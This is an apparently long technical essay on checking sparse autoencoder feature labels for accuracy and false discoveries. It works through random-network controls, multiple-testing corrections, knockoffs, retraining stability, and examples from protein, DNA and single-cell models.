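Biologists have a similar problem when a marker for a broad cell type is missing from one of its subtypes. For example, plasma cells, which produce large amounts of antibody, develop from B cells but largely stop expressing the B-cell marker *MS4A1*. Counting the whole B-cell family with this gene alone would therefore miss them. The usual solution is to use a set of genes that includes one plasma cells express, such as *SDC1*.

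The same approach works for absorbed features. If the "mathematics" feature covers 6,000 snippets and the "algebra" feature covers the other 4,000, counting a snippet when either is active raises sensitivity from 60% to 100%. A biologist can learn something about a plasma cell from the marker's absence, because the cell has stopped using the gene. But the "mathematics" feature is inactive on algebra because of how the SAE divides up the vector, and the model may still treat algebra as mathematics.

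Finding the right set is harder for features. A common way to link a broad feature to a narrow one is to check that the broad one is active whenever the narrow one is. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that this condition isn't sufficient, because a feature that is active very often will appear to be the parent of many unrelated features. The check would also miss pairs affected by absorption, because the broad feature is inactive where the narrow one has replaced it. It makes more sense to collect the snippets that the broad feature misses and see which other features are active on them.

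The set may also have to be large. In an SAE with about 65,000 features, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found around 79 absorbing features per letter, and it took 26 of them to cover half of the absorbed tokens. Many stood for a single word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Adding features can also lower precision. The "st" feature would recover 306 missed tokens for S, but 44% of the tokens that activate it don't start with S.

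Requiring several features to be active at once, as NS-Forest does with marker genes, helps when each feature is too broad, but it would increase the number of cases missed because of absorption. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, Zhang, Lin and colleagues raised the F1 score from 0.45 to 0.77 by requiring five features of a standard SAE instead of one. A classifier that gives each feature a weight can handle both broad features and absorption, although it needs labelled examples.

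Whether several features should share a label depends on what the label is for. Suppose one feature is active only on algebra and another on the rest of mathematics. Someone monitoring text for mathematics needs to find both, so a shared tag such as "mathematics" is useful. Someone reading a circuit needs to tell them apart, which would be impossible from the labels if both were just "mathematics". A library could label the features "algebra" and "mathematics other than algebra" and tag both "mathematics". It should measure sensitivity for the group as well as for each feature.

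### A bad feature or a label that is too broad

Comparing two sets of generated texts can help show whether a feature misses cases because its label is too broad or because the feature itself is unreliable. A researcher can generate one set from the label and the other from the activating examples, as Tian and colleagues do. If the feature is active on most texts based on the examples but few based on the label, the label is probably too broad. If it is inactive on many texts of both kinds, the feature itself is probably unreliable, and rewriting the label is unlikely to help much.

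An absorbed feature would usually look like the first case. The activating examples for the "mathematics" feature contain geometry and calculus but no algebra, and Tian and colleagues instruct the writing model not to introduce kinds of variation that the examples lack. The model would therefore write little or no algebra, and the feature could get a sensitivity near 100% while missing 40% of mathematics. High sensitivity on this test means a feature responds reliably to text like its examples, which may cover only part of the concept in its label.

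If the missed snippets have something in common, such as being about algebra, the label can state the exception. A label such as "starts with S, except in words that have their own feature" is accurate but not very useful, because a reader would need the list of words. When the exceptions are that scattered, it seems fair to call the feature a poor detector of the concept, even if someone could write an accurate label for it.

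A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on labelled activation vectors, can show whether the SAE or the model is responsible for the missed cases. Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE feature matched a probe at identifying first letters. If a probe detects the concept in the snippets that a feature misses, the information is in the activation vector, and the researcher can look for it in other features or use the probe instead. If the probe also misses it, the model may represent the concept only weakly in those snippets, and changing the label or adding features won't recover it.

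## Negative controls and false discoveries

A feature label can score well even when the network behind the feature has learned nothing. To find out how often this happens, researchers run the same procedure on a negative control, a case where they know the effect is absent. For marker genes, ClusterDE uses simulated cells that are all of one type as the negative control.

The obvious control for feature labels is a network with the same layers as the trained one but with random weights, so it has learned nothing from text. If labels describe concepts a model acquired in training, a labelling method should find very few such concepts in the random network.

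### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a famous negative control from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

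*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks. Maps of the pixels that influenced an image classifier can still look plausible after its weights are randomised. Linear probes can extract information from random networks, and circuit-finding methods can produce explanations of them.

In one of the paper's own experiments, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. At every layer, the probe on the trained model did much better than guessing. But at no layer was it significantly better than the probes on the random copies. The test counts how many of the $B$ random copies score at least as well as the trained model:

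$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough for a test at the 5% level.

Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the salmon result but would not change the BERT result. The probes on random copies do predict sentiment, because the words of a review indicate its sentiment and a random network preserves some information about the words.

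The paper's main proposal is to treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. For a feature label, these could be whether the feature is active on a given snippet, short English phrases, and the share of wrong predictions, respectively. The researcher then reports the uncertainty, compares the result with a random control, and checks whether one explanation fits the data better than all others.

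Feature labels often fail the last check. In the earlier algebra example, a balanced test scored "mathematics" at 88.2% and "algebra" at 87.1%, too close to show which label was right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends either reporting all the explanations that fit or asking questions that separate them, as tests with near-miss snippets do. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. The same exemption seems sensible for labels, as long as nobody later treats an exploratory label as a tested one.

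### Good labels in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. They randomised every weight in some versions, but in one they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. They trained SAEs on all the versions and scored the labels of 100 random features per SAE with a fuzzing test.

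In the largest model, the AUCs for the trained and random versions overlapped, so a high average score can't establish that an SAE has found anything the model learned, at least in larger models. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Heap and colleagues also included a version in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. Label scores for this version were close to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect meaningless features, so an inability to detect them does not explain the scores for the other random networks.

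The likely explanation is that random networks preserve structure from their inputs. Suppose an input vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of the words or concepts present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in toy simulations that random layers might make the sparse structure clearer. They leave open whether preserving or amplifying structure matters more in random language models.

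Suppose an SAE on a random network has a feature that is active only on the token "bridge". The label "the word 'bridge'" would be correct, with high precision and sensitivity on new text, because it would describe a regularity in the text that the network passes along. But it would not show that the network had learned about bridges. A random network is therefore a good control for whether a label reflects something the network learned, but not for whether the label is accurate. Chen's check of giving a feature another feature's label is more useful for testing accuracy.

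The features of random and trained networks also differ in ways that label scores don't measure. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features at every layer mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while in the trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

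This suggests focusing on labels that no single token could explain. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages. There is no reason to expect a network with random weights and random embeddings to give translations of a word similar vectors, so a feature that responds to all of them is much better evidence of learning than a feature for the word "bridge". The comparison with random networks should also be quantitative. If the best feature for a concept has an F1 score of 0.80 in the trained model and 0.75 in random copies, training accounts for only a small part of the score.

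### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but randomised part of the SAE. They made three kinds of baseline:

- In the frozen decoder, each feature's direction is random and stays fixed during training.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
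- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a feature is active are random and fixed. Training can still adjust the activation threshold and the decoder.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on four measures: how well the SAE rebuilds activations, how well labels score, how well one feature predicts a known concept, and how cleanly features can be used to edit a fact. A successful edit might move Paris to Japan in the model's outputs while leaving French as the city's language. The results below are for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active features per token.

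| SAE | Variance explained | Concept prediction (chance is 0.50) | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average label score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but their headline figures take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. The soft-frozen SAE, which comes closest, loses over a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over chance in concept prediction. Across several models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better at rebuilding activations in all 30 comparisons, and at concept prediction and fact editing in 41 of 60. Each comparison used only three training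 runs, so the other 19 are weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a feature has practically no chance of lining up closely with a given concept's true direction, but its similarity to that direction could still reach about 0.6.

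For labels, the encoder matters more than the decoder, because a label is a claim about when a feature is active. Both decoder baselines have fully trained encoders, so their high label scores aren't surprising and don't make the labels wrong. The relevant control is the frozen encoder, where only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7 in a test with 50 active and 50 random inactive snippets.

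That 30% of features with random encoder weights is still a useful warning, because their labels reach 0.7, which some researchers use as the minimum for a good label. A label can score 0.7 on this test while fitting only 20 of the 50 active snippets, if the judge rejects all 50 inactive ones. Some of the random features may respond to related text, since a trained model's activation vectors already group similar text together, but the SAE's training did not find those directions.

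Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, the same numbers as in the data.

When some true features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every true feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well without recovering the true features, and rare features are the most likely to be missing.

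It is unclear how well these percentages apply to language models. The true features were independent of each other, which Korznikov and colleagues consider easier than the real case, but they were also more crowded, with 20 active in 100 dimensions compared with 160 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

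### Testing thousands of features at once

The salmon's problem returns whenever a researcher searches a whole dictionary for features related to one concept. Suppose an SAE has 32,000 features, and a researcher tests each for an association with positive sentiment at the 5% level. If no feature is truly associated, the expected number of false positives is

$$32{,}000 \times 0.05 = 1{,}600.$$

Testing every feature against 1,000 concepts would take 32 million tests and give 1.6 million false positives on average. A researcher could easily fill a paper with the most convincing of these.

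The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32,000 tests, a feature needs a p-value below 0.05/32,000, or about 0.0000016. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, whether or not the features are correlated. It suits research in which even one false positive is unacceptable, but it can miss many real associations.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false positives but, like ClusterDE, limits the false discovery rate. For $m$ tests and a target rate $q$, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

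$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

The researcher then selects the $k$ features with the smallest p-values.

Suppose 500 of the 32,000 features are truly associated with sentiment, and 450 of them have very small p-values. A plain 5% cut-off would select these 450 along with about 1,575 false positives, so over three-quarters of the selected features would be false. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg would select about 500 features, roughly 50 of them false. Its p-value cut-off would be about 0.0016, about a thousand times as high as Bonferroni's.

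The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version works however the tests are correlated, but it divides the cut-off by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 11 for 32,000 tests. None of these corrections can fix p-values that are wrong because of double dipping or dependent samples, and none makes a small association useful.

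### Selecting features with knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* controls the false discovery rate in another way, by giving each feature an artificial competitor called a knockoff. The study looks for sentiment features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. It proceeds as follows:

1. Record the activations of all 32,768 features on each sentence, and keep the 512 features with the highest average activation. The method has to estimate how every pair of features varies together, which would be impractical for the full set.
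2. Create a knockoff for each of the 512 features. The knockoffs should have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do. The program creates them without using the sentiment labels.
3. Train a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, the features and their knockoffs. A penalty keeps most of its weights small.
4. Give each feature the score $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight in the classifier and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its knockoff's weight.
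5. Select the features with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest cut-off that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q.$$

As in ClusterDE, the number of large negative scores is a rough estimate of how many large positive ones are due to luck, because a feature that adds nothing to the prediction should do worse than its knockoff as often as it does better. With $q = 0.1$, the cut-off was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or below.

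The 10% guarantee depends on being able to swap any feature with its knockoff without changing the statistical pattern of the data. The study draws its knockoffs from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are usually zero. One of the top ten selected features is exactly zero on 95% of the sentences. A normally distributed knockoff would have almost no exact zeros and many negative values, so it would be easy to tell apart from the real feature. The paper acknowledges the normal approximation in its abstract, but elsewhere it says that the method makes no assumption of normality. The actual false discovery rate could be higher or lower than 10%. Shuffling the sentiment labels and repeating the whole procedure would be an easy negative control, because every feature selected would be a false discovery.

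Even with perfect knockoffs, the guarantee would apply to the average share of false positives over many repetitions. A single run can have a higher share, so the paper overstates this guarantee when it suggests reporting that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". Knockoffs are also partly random, and the study used one random seed, so another run might select a somewhat different set of discoveries.

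The classifier's reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same sentences used to train it. The paper gives this figure for all 1,024 columns in one passage and for the selected features alone in another. If it is for all the columns, it is weak evidence, because an ordinary linear classifier without a penalty would be right on about 72% of 4,096 balanced training sentences even if the 1,024 columns were pure noise. The penalty would lower that baseline, but only a test on new sentences could show how much the features predict.

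The paper also concludes that about 75% of the features it tested carry no information about sentiment. This doesn't follow, because the method limits false positives but not misses. If two features carry the same information, the classifier may put all the weight on one of them, or split it so that neither passes. A feature unrelated to sentiment could also be an excellent detector of French text or legal citations, so the other 383 features should be described as "not selected for sentiment" rather than "not real". The paper also interprets features with strongly negative scores as misleading, although the method assumes that some will occur by chance.

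The first step also limits which features the method can find, because it keeps only those with the highest average activation and discards over 98% of the dictionary before any test. Seven of the top ten selected features are active on more than half of the sentences, and the highest-ranked one is active on 74%. If half of the sentences were positive, a "positive sentiment" label for that feature could have a precision of at most 68% unless the activation threshold were raised. The feature may well help to predict sentiment, but sentiment would be a poor label for it.

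### Whether features return after retraining

Different laboratories can study the same gene, but an SAE feature is the product of a particular training run. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. If a feature appears with one seed but not another, it is harder to argue that it is a basic unit of the model.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama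 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

Label scores were higher on average for features that appeared in more of the SAEs, but some unshared features also had very good labels. One, labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had almost no similarity to it and seemed to respond to parts of words in foreign languages. A feature that is a good detector of what its label describes may therefore be missing from a second SAE.

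*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found more agreement among 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature had a match in 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the features had a match in at least 95% of them, while about 10% had a match in at most 5%. The study counted any decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match, without requiring the encoders to agree. It also used smaller SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose had found to share more features. More training made features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

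Among features with reasonable label scores, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones. Given some labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable from the label alone in 88 of 100 test cases. Labels such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words" therefore deserve some extra suspicion.

A feature can be unstable without being noise. Two SAEs may describe the same part of the activation space with different axes, just as a plane can be described with many different pairs of axes. The study found that unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region, which had fewer effective dimensions than the region of stable features. In a further test on artificial data, 20 true features shared a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs repeatedly found the plane, but the individual features in it reappeared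 only about 25% of the time. It would make more sense to label such features as a group.

Retraining also distinguishes a trained model from a random one where label scores fail. Labels for SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high detection scores, but the share of stable features (those that return after retraining) fell sharply. Stability also depends on the SAE's design. An older design with a plain sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features but explained less of the variance (83% against 89% at similar sparsity), so a high share of stable features doesn't by itself make one SAE better than another.

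The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Under the strict matching rule of Paulo and Belrose, the share of matching features in one design rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. Label scores showed no such trend, and SAEs trained on less data often scored higher than the reference. A researcher who stopped training once the labels looked good might therefore end up with features that would mostly change with more data.

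Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, so these figures don't measure agreement between seeds. In two of their three example pairs, both features have the same position in their dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, this may account for some of the agreement, and SAEs with different seeds might agree less.

A monitor that uses one fixed SAE needs a feature that detects its concept reliably on new text, and it makes little difference whether another SAE has the same feature. The claim that a model has a distinct internal unit for deception is stronger. Anyone who makes it should retrain the SAE with several seeds, report how often a matching feature appears, and test the original label on each match.

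## Labelling features in models of genes, proteins and cells

Most checks of a feature label need a person or a language model to decide whether a concept is present. Researchers now also train models much like language models on protein sequences, DNA and the gene counts of single cells. Biologists have already catalogued a great deal of what such data contain, so a researcher can check a label by comparing the feature with annotations that other people made without the model.

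The catalogues are also necessary, because nobody can read a string of amino acids and see what a feature responds to.

### Protein features and database annotations

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the six layers of a small version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. Each SAE turned 320 neurons into 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations. Many of these are domains, which are stretches of a protein with their own structure or function.

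A domain can be hundreds of amino acids long, while a feature may respond to only a few of them. Simon and Zou therefore measure precision by amino acid and recall (sensitivity) by domain:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active amino acids inside the concept}}{\text{all active amino acids}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one such amino acid}}{\text{all domains}}$$

F1 combines precision and recall as usual. One feature is active on two positions in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinase domains in the test data, and nowhere else. Its recall is 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02 when counted by amino acid, but both are 1 when counted by domain. Counting by domain seems fairer, provided readers know that the feature shows only that the domain is present, not where it begins and ends.

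Recall by domain can overstate how well a feature matches a common concept. A feature active on a random 1% of amino acids would be active on at least one amino acid in 87% of domains that are 200 amino acids long. If such domains made up 40% of all the protein sequence, a share few concepts come close to, precision would be 40% and F1 about 0.55, although the feature had nothing to do with the concept.

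Simon and Zou tried five activation thresholds for every pair of feature and concept, which makes about 22 million combinations per layer, so some high scores could be luck. They therefore chose pairs on 25,000 proteins and tested them on another 25,000. In the best layer, 2,548 features had an F1 above 0.5 on both sets. Across the layers, SAE features covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons per layer passed the same test, and they covered 15 concepts. The two sets of proteins probably include members of the same families, which may have raised the test scores somewhat.

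As a negative control, they also shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs. No feature of the shuffled models matched a biological concept, though hundreds matched a single type of amino acid. This agrees with the earlier results from random language models.

A label can be wrong even when its F1 is above 0.5. Three features matched "TonB-dependent receptor", a barrel-shaped protein in the outer membrane of some bacteria, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first is specific to these receptors, but the other two respond to barrel-shaped proteins more broadly. If their recall is close to 1, their precision is about 66% and 44%. "Beta barrel" would be a better label for both, just as "algebra" was better than "quadratic equations" in the earlier example.

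### Starting from a concept in DNA

The DNA model Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers looked for features with contrastive search, which compares average activations on sequences with and without a concept. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports representations of exon–intron boundaries (where the coding parts of a gene meet the non-coding parts), protein structure, and prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Goodfire, the company that did the interpretability work, adds in *Interpreting Evo 2* that it checked many of the features with Simon and Zou's domain-based F1.

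In one search, researchers introduced mutations into thousands of human coding sequences, rather than relying on a catalogue, and looked for features that responded. They found one that was more active after frameshifts and premature stop signals, which usually ruin a protein, than after milder changes. Because they had made the mutations themselves, they knew where each one was and that the sequences were otherwise the same.

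The prophage feature shows how much a label can depend on the examples used to choose it. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the feature is active on known prophages and on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a defence. It stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers, which they took as evidence that the model links spacers with viruses instead of memorising viral sequences. But a scrambled spacer contains no viral sequence, so the feature must be responding at least partly to the surrounding repeats, and "viral DNA" doesn't quite describe it.

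Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the same feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It was clean in some genomes but noisy or active in the wrong places in others. After smoothing the signal and merging nearby hits, they measured the correlation between predicted and true prophage positions, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional program scored about 0.79. This is a good result for one feature out of 32,768, and it supports the label in general. However, the variation between genomes shows that a few clean plots from one genome can't establish how well a label holds elsewhere.

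### Gene-set enrichment

Models of single cells take gene counts as input, so the evidence for what a feature represents is usually a list of genes. Researchers turn this list into a label using gene-set enrichment, which tests whether the list contains more genes from a known set than expected by chance. The sets come from catalogues such as the Gene Ontology, which links genes to biological processes.

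Suppose a model covers 10,000 genes, of which 100 belong to the set "B cell activation", and a researcher takes the 20 genes most associated with a feature. A random list of 20 would contain on average

$$20 \times \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 0.2$$

genes from the set. If the feature's list contains four, that is 20 times as many as expected, and the chance of getting four or more is about 0.00004. Fisher's exact test gives this probability.

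Another version uses the whole ranking instead of a cut-off. In the simplest form, the program goes down the ranked list and keeps a running score, which rises at each gene in the set and falls at every other gene. Suppose ten genes are ranked and the set contains those at ranks 1, 2 and 4. The score rises by 1/3 for each gene in the set and falls by 1/7 for each of the others, so it peaks at 0.86. Only 4 of the 120 possible placements of three genes give a peak at least that high, so the p-value is about 0.03.

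scFeatureLens, the program introduced in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, combines enrichment with a differential expression test. For each feature, it takes the 1% of cells with the highest activation and up to 1,000 cells with none, and runs a t-test on every gene. It then tests the resulting genes against Gene Ontology terms that cover between 20 and 500 of them. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, an atlas of features from two models called Geneformer and scGPT, skips the differential expression test. It takes the 20 genes on which a feature is most active and compares them with five catalogues.

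| Method | Model | Active features | Features with at least one term |
|---|---|---|---|
| scFeatureLens | multiDGD | 5,318 | 82% |
| scFeatureLens | Geneformer | 7,073 | 75% |
| Atlas | Geneformer, all 18 layers | 82,525 | 52% |
| Atlas | scGPT, all 12 layers | 24,527 | 31% |

The percentages depend heavily on the procedure. scFeatureLens recorded every term with a p-value below 0.01, and the catalogue contributed at least 2,596 terms. If those p-values were not corrected for the number of terms, chance would produce an average of about 26 matches per feature. Because the terms overlap, these false matches would tend to be concentrated in some features. Features averaged 95 terms with multiDGD and 49 with Geneformer. The atlas corrected for multiple tests, so its lower percentages are probably closer to the truth.

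### Changing one gene at a time

A gene's expression can differ between two groups of cells without influencing the feature. B cells express both *MS4A1* and *CD79A*, so a differential expression test would list both genes for a B-cell feature, even if only one influenced the feature.

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, address this by changing the input. For a cell $x$ that strongly activates a feature $f$, they find the most similar cell on which the feature is zero. They then replace one gene's value in $x$ with its value in the similar cell, run the model again, and record the drop:

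$$a_g = f(x) - f(x^{(g)}),$$

where $x^{(g)}$ is the original cell with only gene $g$ replaced. Suppose the B-cell feature has an activation of 8, which falls to 3 when they replace *MS4A1* and to 7.5 when they replace *CD79A*. The scores are 5 and 0.5, so the model relies mainly on *MS4A1*. Claye and colleagues average the scores over ten strongly activating cells and three similar cells for each. They then use the ranking for gene-set enrichment.

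When they replaced many genes in order of importance, activation fell faster with their ranking than with one based on differential expression. This check is useful but fairly easy to pass, because their ranking already measures how much each gene changes the activation.

Replacing one gene at a time can also miss redundant genes. If either of two genes is enough to keep a feature fully active, replacing only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Replacing genes in pairs would reveal this, but 1,200 genes make about 720,000 pairs.

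Claye and colleagues showed an immunologist the top genes for 20 random features and 20 neurons from each of two models, without revealing which were which. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but for nearly half of the features, neither the expert nor the enrichment test produced an interpretation.

### Many labels, little knowledge of regulation

A transcription factor is a protein that raises or lowers the activity of other genes. If a model has learned which genes each factor controls, some of its features might reflect this. The atlas tested this with data from cells in which biologists had silenced one gene at a time. It ran data for 100 silenced genes, 48 of which encode transcription factors, through Geneformer and looked for features whose activation changed.

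Silencing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. For each transcription factor, the atlas then used an enrichment test to see whether the top genes of the changed features included the factor's known targets. They did for 3 of the 48 factors, or 6%. Over half of Geneformer's features had matched some term in a catalogue.

These results are compatible because enrichment tests only whether genes belong together. Genes in the same process tend to rise and fall together, and a model that learns to predict some genes from others can use this pattern without learning what controls them. If factor R turns on genes A and B, all three will be high in the same cells. The same pattern would appear if A controlled R, or if something else controlled all three. A feature active on R, A and B could be correctly labelled with the process they share, but the label would not show which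 gene controls the others.

A factor's targets may also be spread over many processes. Suppose R controls 40 genes, with a few each in cell division, metabolism and the response to stress. Silencing R would slightly change the features for all three processes, but R's targets would be a minority of the genes on each feature's list. A model could therefore fail the test even if it had excellent features for processes.

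The test also has weaknesses. It used only 20 cells per silenced gene and relied on TRRUST, a catalogue that covers only a fraction of the factors' real targets. The atlas had only 112 matches between a feature and a factor's targets among the roughly 4,600 features in the layer tested, so few features could have passed. If each of the 48 factors had a 5% chance of passing by luck, an average of 2.4 would pass, only slightly fewer than the 3 that did.

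Training the SAE on several tissues instead of one cell line raised the number from three to five, but none of the original three was among them. The atlas concludes that the model is the bottleneck. The experiment does suggest that more varied training data for the SAE would not help much, but it can't show whether the model lacks the information or the catalogue lacks the targets.

A follow-up suggests that the TRRUST catalogue is partly responsible for the weak match. In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off one feature at a time and recorded which features in later layers changed. He used the top genes of the linked features to predict which genes each transcription factor controls. The predictions matched TRRUST only 1.12 times as often as expected by chance, but they matched a catalogue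 of sites where transcription factors bind DNA 2.06 times as often as expected by chance.

The second catalogue is broad, however. It counts 37.5% of all possible factor-gene pairs as matches, and a factor can bind near a gene without controlling it. Kendiukhov also tested whether the links predicted the direction in which genes change after silencing. The predictions beat a simple baseline by 0.03 percentage points in one cell line and 0.35 in another. The models may contain a weak trace of regulation, but a label such as "genes controlled by GATA1" would need much stronger evidence than enrichment.

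### Features that match nothing in the catalogue

A feature without a catalogue term may stand for something biologists haven't described, or for nothing. The catalogues have large gaps. Claye and colleagues found that the Gene Ontology listed no biological process for 270 of the 1,200 genes in their scGPT data and 5,113 of the 8,000 genes used by scVI, their other model. An enrichment test based on the listed processes couldn't label a feature that responds only to such genes.

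Simon and Zou tried to describe protein features without relying on matches to Swiss-Prot concepts. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written information about proteins that activate a feature to different degrees, and had it write a description of the feature. The model then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and real activation was 0.72. How well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well its description predicted activation, so many features that match no concept probably still follow a pattern. The test proteins were spread over all levels of activation, and the predictions might be less accurate on a random sample, where most proteins would barely activate the feature.

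The atlas offers weaker evidence. It groups features that tend to be active together into modules, and reports that 95% to 98.5% of its unlabelled Geneformer features share a module with labelled ones. But each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which together contain at least 96% of all features, so nearly any feature would share a module with labelled ones, as the atlas acknowledges. Only 2% to 3% of the unlabelled features formed groups of their own based on shared genes.

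An unlabelled feature can also reliably detect something that isn't biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* finds features for technical signals, which are differences caused by how a laboratory handled or measured the cells. Such a feature might reappear after retraining and pass a test on held-out cells from the same laboratory, so only a test on cells from other laboratories would show that it is technical.

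Gaps in a catalogue also lower the measured precision of good labels. One feature is active on a conserved position in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. Simon and Zou found one protein that strongly activated this feature but had no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. Another database listed the pattern for that protein, so the apparent false positive probably reflected a missing annotation.

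Most false positives may not be like this. Lindsey and colleagues examined all 305 regions that at least two of their DNA models had flagged as prophages but the reference annotations had not. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 were mostly weak signals or other kinds of mobile DNA. A researcher who looked only at the most convincing cases could easily have concluded that the errors were in the annotations rather than the models.

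### Broad terms and shared data

Ranking enrichment results by p-value favours broad terms. Suppose a feature's list contains 200 of 10,000 genes. By chance, the list would be expected to include 10 genes from a broad term with 500 genes and 0.4 from a narrow term with 20. If it actually includes 25 from the broad term and three from the narrow one, the p-values are about 0.00002 and 0.007. The broad term ranks higher, even though its enrichment is 2.5-fold and the narrow term's is 7.5-fold.

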